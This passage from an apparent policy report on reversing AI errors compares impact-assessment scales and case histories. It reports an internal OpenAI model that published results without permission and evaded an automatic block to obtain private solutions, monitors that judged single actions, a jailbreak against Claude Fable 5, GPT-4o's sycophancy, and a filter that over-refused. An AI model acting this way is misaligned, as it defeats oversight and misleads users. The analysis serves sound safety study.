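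Research on AI agents has given little attention to reversing their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back an agent's mistakes. Methods for undoing external effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

Restoring a backup does not reverse payments or recall messages. O'Brien and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. Switching off such software prevents further trades but does not reverse completed ones, because the other firms involved have no reason to give up their gains.

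Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that in July 2026, while carrying out test tasks, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information about an unsolved murder to a US police website. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* also reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete false visa applications through the US State Department's website. Anthropic can tell the police that the tip was false, but it can't give back any time officers spent on it.

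Some physical injuries can heal, but others are permanent, and death is irreversible. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. According to the Centre for Future Generations, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious compared with competitors' cars. Uber could take its cars off the road and turn the brake back on, but those corrections could only protect other pedestrians.

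### Why reversal becomes harder with time

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is part of many other services.

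A person who has used an AI system for a week can usually go back to working without it. After two years, they may be out of practice, and their notes and routines may depend on the system. A firm may have rewritten its software around the system and let go of the staff who did the work. If it loses the system, it has to hire and train new staff while its customers wait. A school can replace its lesson plans by the next term, but pupils who should have learned to write essays while the old plans were in use have already moved up a year or left.

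Withdrawing an AI system that people depend on can itself do harm, and O'Brien and colleagues think it could cause deaths in some industries. Dependence makes a mistaken release harder to correct, but it does not show that the release was a mistake, since people often depend on a system because it is useful.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced a small version of this problem with text files. An agent made a mistaken edit to a file, and then someone else made a legitimate one. Restoring the saved original removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's work. A more careful method, which merged the versions, kept the later work if the edits were in separate paragraphs. If the edits overlapped, it made no automatic correction. Undoing a mistake can erase more work the longer the mistake has been in place.

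Gans's model of reversible adoption can show how this affects the case for early release. Suppose that withdrawing a fully adopted technology costs society c, because people have come to depend on it. Early release is then worthwhile as long as

µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb + δc).

With the earlier values (b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9), the limit was 0.32 when withdrawal was free. If withdrawal costs as much as one period's benefit (c = 1), the limit falls to 0.28. At c = 4, it is 0.20, the same as for a planner who can never learn anything. A warning no longer helps at that point because withdrawal costs as much as putting up with the harm for another period.

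### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the larger problems were obvious, people had built towns and working lives around driving.

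Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem. He advised decision-makers to assume that they would make mistakes and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake would come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime, and be quick and cheap to fix. He also advised them to keep alternatives available so that society does not come to depend on a single technology.

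Both halves of the dilemma need some adjustment for AI. Pre-deployment evaluation can reveal some harms while change is still easy, so ignorance at the start is partly a choice. A developer can also replace a model on its own servers far more cheaply than a country can rebuild its roads, though changing what other people have built around the model is expensive.

Collingridge's advice doesn't favour early release as such, because a three-week delay to finish some tests is also easy to correct. The developer can end it at any time, though the delay still has downsides, as a faulty release does. His advice does favour a small trial over general release, and a hosted model over open weights, when their benefits are similar. When the benefits differ, always choosing the most correctable option can be wasteful. For example, a hospital that pays radiologists to read every scan a second time, so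 that it can stop using its AI system at any moment, may be spending too much on flexibility.

### When small errors add up

The corrections described so far depend on somebody noticing a failure, and many errors are too small to be noticed. Suppose the benefits office now uses an AI system to summarise 2,000 case files a week, and 1% of the summaries leave out something important, such as a claimant's disability. A caseworker who spots an omission can fix it in five minutes by checking the original file.

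After a year, the office has 104,000 summaries, of which about 1,040 are wrong. Fixing those would take less than 90 hours, but nobody knows which they are, so the staff would have to check every file. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 17,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people.

The wrong summaries will also have affected later decisions. Caseworkers may have refused claims because of them, and the system may have used them to write new summaries. If the office destroys original files after twelve months, it starts to lose the only evidence of what the summaries left out. Each error was easy to correct when the system made it, but the office cannot restore accurate records once the original files are gone.

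O'Brien and colleagues recognise that some serious risks may never appear as a clear incident, and they doubt whether deployment corrections would work against them. A threshold for individual failures would not help the benefits office, because no single summary is bad enough to reach it. The office could instead check a random 100 summaries a week, which would take about 17 hours and find one omission on average. Within a month or two, it would have a fair idea of its error rate. It would have to keep the original files until it was satisfied with the results.

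Small decisions can add up in the same way even if none of them is an error. One school that replaces written essays with AI-assisted projects can easily switch back. If most schools do it, examination boards may drop the essay and colleges may stop training teachers to mark it. A school that wants to return to essays will then have no suitable examination for its pupils.

### Who can undo what

The table summarizes the kinds of release and harm. The times are rough estimates for a case in which someone has already noticed the problem and decided to act.

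| Kind of release | Harm | What can be undone, and by whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal or limited | Further faulty output | The developer can stop all of it | Minutes to hours |
| General, on the developer's servers | Further faulty output | The developer can stop it, but dependent customers need a fallback | Minutes to hours, or longer without a fallback |
| Open weights | Further faulty output | Each holder of a copy can update or delete it | No limit; some copies will remain |
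| Limited or general | Abilities copied through outputs | The developer can stop further collection, but can't recall copies | Hours for collection; never for existing copies |
| Any | Disclosed information | The owner can replace a password or card number; nobody can recall a method or a medical history | Hours to days, or never |
| Any, with access to tools | Deleted data | Whoever holds a separate copy can restore it | Minutes to days; never without a copy |
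| Any, with access to tools | Payments | The recipient or a bank can return the money | Days to weeks, if they agree |
| Any, with access to tools | Messages | The sender can correct them, but can't undo what recipients have already done | Hours for a correction |
| Any | Injury or death | Doctors can treat some injuries; nobody can reverse a death | Weeks to years, or never |
| Any, after long use | Dependence | Users, firms and schools can rebuild skills and find substitutes | Months to years |
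| Any, after long use | Many small errors | The organisation using the system can recheck its records if it kept the originals | Months to years; never without the originals |

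## How do governments and developers grade reversibility?

Anyone who argues that an AI system can be released early because its errors are reversible needs a way to tell which errors can be reversed. Canada grades individual government systems, and the grade determines which checks a department must carry out. Reversibility is also a criterion in the European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, mostly for deciding which kinds of system or risk need special attention.

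### Canada's four impact levels

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make, or help make, decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The duty comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels. The table gives the definitions and main duties in the April 2023 version, which the government has since amended.

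| Level | Impact | Reversibility and duration | Outside review | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | "reversible and brief" | None | The system alone | Nobody |
| II | Moderate | "likely reversible and short-term" | At least one expert | The system alone | Nobody |
| III | High | "difficult to reverse" and ongoing | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
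| IV | Very high | "irreversible and perpetual" | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

This structure seems to have largely survived the amendments. Guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) still requires expert review at Level II and above. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI agents, describes a final decision by a human as mandatory at the two highest levels, though it cites the 2023 text.

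Departments can't avoid the assessment by calling a release a pilot. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a small trial counts as real use if its outputs contribute to decisions about actual clients. But the directive covers only systems that contribute to such decisions. A chatbot that merely directs people to government websites is outside it, and one that explains appeal deadlines probably is too, because it makes no decisions about people. The benefits office's chatbot, whose wrong deadline led some claimants to give up their flats, might therefore never have been graded.

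### How much reversibility counts

A points score determines a system's level, although the definitions suggest that reversibility largely does. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, describes a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is at Level I, one that scores up to 50% is at Level II, and so on. An older version of the page presented reversibility and duration as the criteria that distinguish the levels, while the current version lists them alongside the setting in which the system operates and the risks of its data.

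In completed assessments, the answer "reversible" adds one point and "brief" adds another. If the worst answers add four points each, to match the four levels, changing both answers from best to worst would add six points. That is less than 4% of the maximum score, while each level covers about 25%. A department could therefore call its system's effects irreversible and perpetual and still be at Level I.

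Missing information lowers the score further. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the fewest points, so a department that doesn't know whether an error can be reversed chooses "reversible". This is a poor rule for a partly evaluated system, because the system looks safer when its department knows less about it. The department must repeat the assessment before real use begins, but this helps only if the department has learned more by then.

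Precautions can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 46 risk points has 27% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. After the deduction it has 23%, which puts it at Level I, where it no longer needs expert review. Departments earn some mitigation points for measures that help reverse mistakes, such as a way for clients to challenge a decision. They also earn points for privacy assessments and consultations, which may be worthwhile but don't undo a wrong decision.

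### A benefits system graded "reversible"

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how that department used the scale. Officers may need to recalculate an unemployment insurance benefit when new information arrives about a claim. About 300,000 such tasks arise in a normal year, and during the pandemic there were more than 1.7 million. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change, so that officers could work on the others.

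The department graded the effects as reversible and brief. In the form's box for explaining that answer, it wrote a paragraph about reducing the backlog and did not describe how anyone would reverse a mistake. It used the same paragraph to explain several other answers.

The grade has some basis, since an officer can reopen a closed claim and pay what is owed, and a large backlog also keeps people waiting for money. But the department describes the worst case as a claimant who is due a higher benefit but whose case the model marks as needing no change. That claimant receives no new decision to question, and at Level I the department did not have to tell claimants that it was using the system. It also reported no mechanism for collecting users' feedback. Officers would recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it, but an underpaid claimant might have no reason to ask. The other safeguard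 was random manual checks of cases the model expected to leave unchanged, but the form doesn't give the number of cases checked.

The department also reported that the model "accurately identifies claims with no change" 90% of the time. This could mean that 90% of the cases it marks "no change" really need none, so one in ten closed cases is closed wrongly. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of the cases that need no change, which would leave the number of wrongly closed cases unknown. Readers can't judge how much harm would have to be reversed without knowing which meaning the department intended.

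The system scored 30 points, or 18% on the current 169-point scale. The worst answers on reversibility and duration would raise its score only to about 21%, which is still Level I. A separate unemployment insurance assessment in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that replaces a human decision, and its answers are also "reversible" and "brief".

### European criteria and OpenAI's

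The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of AI systems for uses it lists as high-risk, and Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to that list. Under the text adopted in 2024, the Commission must consider, among other criteria, how far a system's outcomes are "easily corrigible or reversible", taking into account the technical means of correcting them. The Act does not score reversibility, but outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights can never count as easily reversible.

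Under that rule, a provider can't argue that a violation of someone's rights is minor because a court can later correct it. But the rule treats a wrongful arrest that lasts an hour the same as one that lasts a year. To rank such harms, the Commission has to use its other criteria, including how severe the harm is and how many people it could affect.

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider how grave, probable and reversible a harm would be, and how many people it would reach. The method follows a human rights tradition, set out in the United Nations' guiding principles for business, that treats a harm as remediable if those affected can return to a position at least equivalent to the one they had before. Assessors therefore judge reversibility by the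 situation of the people affected. The method also gives those people a role in the assessment. This helps because a benefits claimant, for example, may know about a loan or a missed rent payment that the benefits office has no record of.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers risks on a much larger scale. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to identify "systemic" risks, meaning those that could affect the whole EU market or society. The code lists characteristics that can contribute to such a risk, including high velocity, where harm may arrive faster than anyone can respond, and effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, though a risk can be systemic without either.

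OpenAI uses reversibility as one test of which dangerous abilities to track under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage) and substantially new, and its harm must be either instantaneous or irremediable. The last condition fits the reasoning behind iterative deployment, because OpenAI can respond to a slow, repairable harm after it appears but has to prepare beforehand for one that is immediate or beyond repair.

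That reasoning assumes that someone notices slow harms. Faulty case summaries like the benefits office's cause harm over time, and an assessor might decide that the harm from each one can be remedied, though the combined harm may not be.

### One suspension under several instruments

Suppose a benefits office introduces a system that suspends payments when it finds signs of undeclared income. It wrongly suspends payments to a claimant who receives €900 a month. Three weeks later an officer spots the mistake and the office pays everything it owes. By then the claimant has missed the rent and borrowed at high interest, and the landlord has begun eviction proceedings.

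A Canadian department would have to assess this system, because judging whether someone has hidden income takes more than applying a fixed rule. Staff would answer "reversible" and "brief" if they thought about the payment, but could reasonably choose worse answers to both questions if they thought about the home. Either way, most of the score would come from other questions, such as whether the clients are particularly vulnerable and whether the stakes are very high. Employment and Social Development Canada answered no to both of these last questions for people claiming unemployment insurance.

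The EU's AI Act already lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so nobody would need to grade this system's reversibility to classify it. If the Commission were considering such a system for the first time, it would have to treat a wrongful suspension that harmed a fundamental right as not easily reversible. The Act's preamble connects benefit decisions with the right to social protection, so repaying the €900 would probably not make the suspension count as easily reversible.

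| Instrument | What reversibility helps decide | Who judges it | Likely result for the suspension system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Which checks a department must carry out | The department | "Reversible" if it considers the payment, worse if it considers the home |
| EU AI Act, Article 7 | Whether to add a use to the high-risk list | The European Commission | Already listed; not easily reversible if it harms a fundamental right |
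| HUDERIA | How severe a risk to rights is | Whoever carries out the assessment, with affected people | Depends on whether the claimant keeps or regains an equivalent home |
| EU code of practice | Whether a risk is systemic | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | Not a systemic risk |
| OpenAI's framework | Which dangerous abilities to track | OpenAI | Far below the threshold for severe harm |

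All five give permanent harm more weight than temporary harm. Their assessments of this claimant's case differ mainly because they measure different things. The Canadian department can consider whether its own decision is reversible, while HUDERIA's assessors must consider whether the harm to the person is. The code and OpenAI's framework cover only harm on a much larger scale than the loss of one home, so a system's exclusion from them is no evidence that its errors are reversible.

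### When is a loss irreversible?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in his work on precaution, including *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), that nearly every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody can have the same afternoon twice. By that standard, every AI error would be irreversible, and the grade wouldn't distinguish between errors. Every delay would be irreversible too, since a patient who waits a month for a useful system doesn't get the month back.

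Sunstein distinguishes two more useful meanings. The first, used by economists, is the loss of option value, as in the wetland example. That loss is a quantity, so an assessor can compare it with the benefits of the step. The second is the loss of something with no adequate substitute, such as a species, which even a large amount of money may not make up for. Under either meaning, an assessor has to judge how much the loss matters, which can't be determined only from whether the lost thing can be physically restored.

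A usable grade therefore needs thresholds for how serious the harm is and how much repair would cost. A claimant can't get back an hour spent on the telephone, but that loss is too minor to make an error count as irreversible. Losing a flat is serious, but the error may be reversible at a cost someone will accept if the office can find the claimant a similar flat nearby for €5,000. It probably isn't if the claimant's children have had to change schools or no similar flat exists. The Canadian levels describe degrees of reversibility but don't specify how much repair may cost or who has to pay.

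A single grade also hides how outcomes vary between people. "Likely reversible" is accurate for most people who got the wrong appeal deadline from the benefits office's chatbot, but wrong for those who gave up their homes. If the office graded each outcome separately, it would see that it needed a quick way to find the people who had missed the deadline.

### Who assigns the grade, and who checks it

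Departments in Canada grade their own systems, and a senior official in the department is responsible for the result. Departments have a reason to prefer a low grade, since it brings less work. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that the Canadian form, unlike the others in that classroom study, calculates the score as the respondent answers. Respondents can therefore easily see which answer would lower the level, though this doesn't show that anyone has taken advantage of it.

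Expert review, the main outside check, begins only at Level II, so a department that wrongly grades its system at Level I also avoids the reviewers who might have objected. The other checks are weaker. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat oversees compliance, and departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can see that the explanation on the unemployment insurance form doesn't fit the question. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises the questionnaire for "seemingly subjective" yes-or-no questions that leave no room to elaborate. The reversibility question does leave room for an explanation, but this achieves little if nobody rejects irrelevant answers.

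In a consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed stronger checks. Before launching a system, departments would send the Secretariat a summary of how it met the requirements. They would also record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. The records could also show whether harms that a department had called reversible were in fact reversible. The 2023 directive already required departments to monitor outcomes and update their assessments, but not to compare the original grade with what happened.

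None of the five instruments measures detection lag directly. Canada's question about how long effects last could include it, but only if the assessor counts the time before anyone notices the harm as well as the time needed to repair it. "High velocity" in the EU code and "instantaneous" in OpenAI's framework describe how quickly harm occurs, not how quickly it is noticed. A wrongly closed claim, for example, can cause harm immediately and go unnoticed for a year.

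Even careful assessors may disagree about potential harms. In tests of *Farsight* (2024), a tool that helps people building AI applications foresee harms, seven raters judged 895 possible harms, with three raters for each. Their agreement averaged 0.09 on severity and 0.14 on likelihood, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three experts did little better when they rated a language model's answers about mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026). A single expert's rating of potential harm had a reliability of 0.19, and the study treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

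Neither study tested reversibility scales, which might be easier to use because they concern something more concrete. But the experts disagreed because they took different clinical approaches, and adding more raters would not remove that kind of disagreement. If one official grades the payment and another grades the claimant's home, the average of their grades would not accurately describe either one.

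A department could test its reversibility grade against its own records. Employment and Social Development Canada's system logs every recommendation and the version of the model that made it. A year after launch, officers could recalculate a random sample of closed claims, find the underpaid claimants and ask how the shortfall had affected them. The department could then estimate how long errors had gone unnoticed and how many claimants a late payment would fully compensate.

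## How long have errors taken to find and correct?

Five cases give some idea of how long correction takes. Three involve recent AI models: an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, an internal OpenAI model that ignored its limits, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the company suspended three days after launch. The other two, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, were government systems that wrongly accused people of owing money. Both followed fixed rules and were far simpler than today's models, but they are useful because their histories run from the first complaints to the final repayments.

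### A flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, and by Friday everyone had it. This version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users reported that it supported "outright delusions", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

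*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual checks, which OpenAI had completed before the release. Standard test sets covered mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Staff spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it. The test results were generally good and the trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users' response. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while.

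The trial probably missed the fault for the same reason that training caused it. One of the changes had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI then asked other users whether they liked the result, and they did. A larger trial of the same kind would have had the same result. Guerreiro and colleagues' case for limited release assumes that a developer can learn a lot from the first few users, but that is true only if the developer measures something that the fault makes worse.

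Staff recognised the problem by the Sunday after the update's release. Late that night they changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the effect. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid introducing new faults. The problem therefore took about three days to detect and about two more to correct.

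ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's two accounts include no estimate of how many users made a serious decision because the model encouraged it, but at a hypothetical rate of one in 100,000, it would be 5,000 people. The accounts describe better tests and a promise to block future launches over bad behaviour, but no attempt to reach people who had already taken the model's advice.

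### The lawsuits, and a withdrawal that didn't last

The rollback restored the previous version of GPT-4o, which several families allege was also dangerous. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion from November 2025 that describes eight lawsuits, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By the families' accounts, 16-year-old Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, before the faulty update, and the other four died between June and August, after OpenAI had removed it. If the allegations are true, the quick correction in April fixed the most obvious form of a fault that lasted much longer.

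The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Some also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week in May 2024 so it could launch GPT-4o before a Google product. OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case and attributes the harm to misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

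None of this is proven. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court began coordinating 12 cases in February 2026 and that its judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the small local outlet The San Francisco Focal, reports that the number of coordinated cases had grown to 33 by 1 December.

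Eight US states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had misled people about ChatGPT's safety and failed to protect children. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical, so the eight suits shouldn't count as eight independent findings. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no system is perfect and that the company had added protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*

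OpenAI had meanwhile removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner and protested, some in open distress. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to restore it for paying customers. OpenAI had been replacing an old product, not withdrawing it for safety reasons, but a safety withdrawal would have met the same protests.

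OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after its first attempt in August. The company said that by then only about 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, had died the day before the removal. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan for stopping her seizure medication and urged her not to tell her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI's spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said the company had since discontinued the model. Discontinuing it protects later users. If the August removal had lasted, Wan could not have consulted GPT-4o in the app that winter, though nobody knows what its successor would have told her.

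### A pause inside OpenAI

The internal OpenAI model that published its results without permission had passed tests designed for models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one kept trying, sometimes for an hour or more. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and continued after an automatic check had blocked it. OpenAI's safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, and each action could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

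OpenAI does not date the incidents or the pause that followed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* puts the unauthorised post at least ten weeks before the company disclosed it on 20 July 2026, so no later than mid-May. By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for "several weeks". The correction therefore probably took at least a month, much longer than the GPT-4o rollback. Staff could not simply go back to an earlier version, because earlier versions lacked the persistence that made this model useful.

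OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews everything the model has done in a session and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. When staff replayed some of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was minor. The replay covered few cases, and the model doesn't behave identically each time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI has seen no serious evasion since it restored access.

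The unauthorised post described a method for training a small language model faster, which is the goal of a public contest. Six successive record-breaking entries later credited the method. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing.

OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, since use revealed failures that its tests had missed. This is partly right, but OpenAI learned of the failures from a few monitored employees, so the episode supports limited deployment. General release would have revealed the same failures while exposing far more people to them.

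### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use, but has stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. Nobody had found a technique that broadly defeated the safeguards, although Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

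Researchers at Amazon then found a narrow technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report. It feared that hostile actors could get around the safeguards and had already asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Late on Friday 12 June, it ordered the company to end all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody.

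The strength of the evidence is disputed. Anthropic objected that the order gave no details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that eight other models, some much weaker, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in calling the problem minor, but its claim about the other models is specific enough to be checked independently. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's own testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

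The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Access returned the next day, about 18 days after the suspension. Anthropic had described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. During the suspension, these users could still use the company's other models, so they lost only Fable 5's advantages over those models.

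Part of that loss continued after the model came back. The new filter stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Some users also complained that the model refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

No public evidence shows that anyone used the technique to do harm, so the suspension may have been a false alarm. Gans's model leaves out false alarms, but we can add them. Suppose a safe technology has a 20% chance of triggering a mistaken warning that leads the planner to withdraw it for the whole second period. With the earlier values, the limit for early release falls from 0.32 to 0.30, or to 0.27 if the chance is 50%. A government that can order quick withdrawals makes a developer's promise to correct errors more believable, but it reduces the value of early release if it often acts on weak evidence.

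### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme commonly called Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the department often had only an annual figure from the tax office, which it divided evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the next six. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the system assumed she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported no income, and calculated a debt. She then had to show that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old.

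The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 of a legal problem with the scheme's method. The department started the scheme in July 2015 and moved it online in 2016, after a trial with a small group of people. The trial could not show whether the method was lawful. By January 2017, complaints about false debts were national news.

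In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that the averaged figures did not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not learn from his ruling. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in court.

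When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid A$751 million. The government had announced refunds in May 2020, and the settlement added A$112 million. In September 2025, ten years after the Robodebt scheme began, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The refunds and compensation could not help the two young men whose mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

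Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and, when they didn't match, sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without human involvement. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

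Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated findings that August. It later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings and reversed about 85% of the 40,195 that the system had made alone, and about 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The 44% reversal rate suggests that human review may not correct a faulty system, because staff who start from an accusation of fraud may confirm it. By August 2017 the agency had refunded about US$21 million. The state fought a separate claim for damages until 2022, when it agreed to pay US$20 million.

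### The dates compared

| Case | Tests before use | Harm began | Someone recognised it | Correction | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Usual tests and a user trial; none measured sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | Rollback on 28–29 April | Decisions people made on its advice |
| GPT-4o overall | Allegedly one hurried week | Allegedly by April 2025 | In dispute | Removed on 7 August 2025, restored within days, retired on 13 February 2026 | Alleged deaths; 33 coordinated lawsuits by December 2026 |
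| OpenAI's long-running model | Tests designed for shorter tasks | By mid-May 2026 | Date not published | Paused, then restored some weeks before 20 July | Others kept using the method it published |
| Claude Fable 5 | Thousands of hours of attacks on its safeguards | No harm shown | By 12 June 2026 | Suspended on 12 June, restored with a new filter on 1 July | More harmless requests refused |
| Robodebt | Small trial of the online version | July 2015 | Late 2014 by lawyers; January 2017 by the public | Averaging stopped in November 2019; refunds from 2020 | Deaths, years of distress, compensation still unsettled in 2025 |
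| MiDAS | Unclear | October 2013 | By April 2015 | Full automation stopped in August 2015; refunds until 2017 | Damage to finances and reputations; settlement in 2022 |

### What made correction fast or slow

Every organisation in the table had central control, so central control can't explain the differences. The Australian department could have stopped sending debt notices as quickly as OpenAI replaced its update, but it didn't stop until almost three years after the public outcry and five years after the lawyers' warning.

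Errors were corrected much faster when complaints reached people who could change the system. Anyone could see the flattering answers, and users posted examples where OpenAI's senior staff would find them. A benefits claimant with a false debt usually reached an officer who could reopen that one case but could not change the method, so each successful objection left the scheme running with one fewer person complaining. MiDAS made this worse by treating an unanswered questionnaire as a sign of guilt, even when the person had never seen it and so could hardly complain about it.

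Good records also helped. OpenAI could replay its model's failures because it had kept the sessions. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which some customers dislike, so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. But records do little to speed up corrections if nobody examines them. Australia and Michigan both had enough data to identify their wrong findings, but did so only after they had stopped making them.

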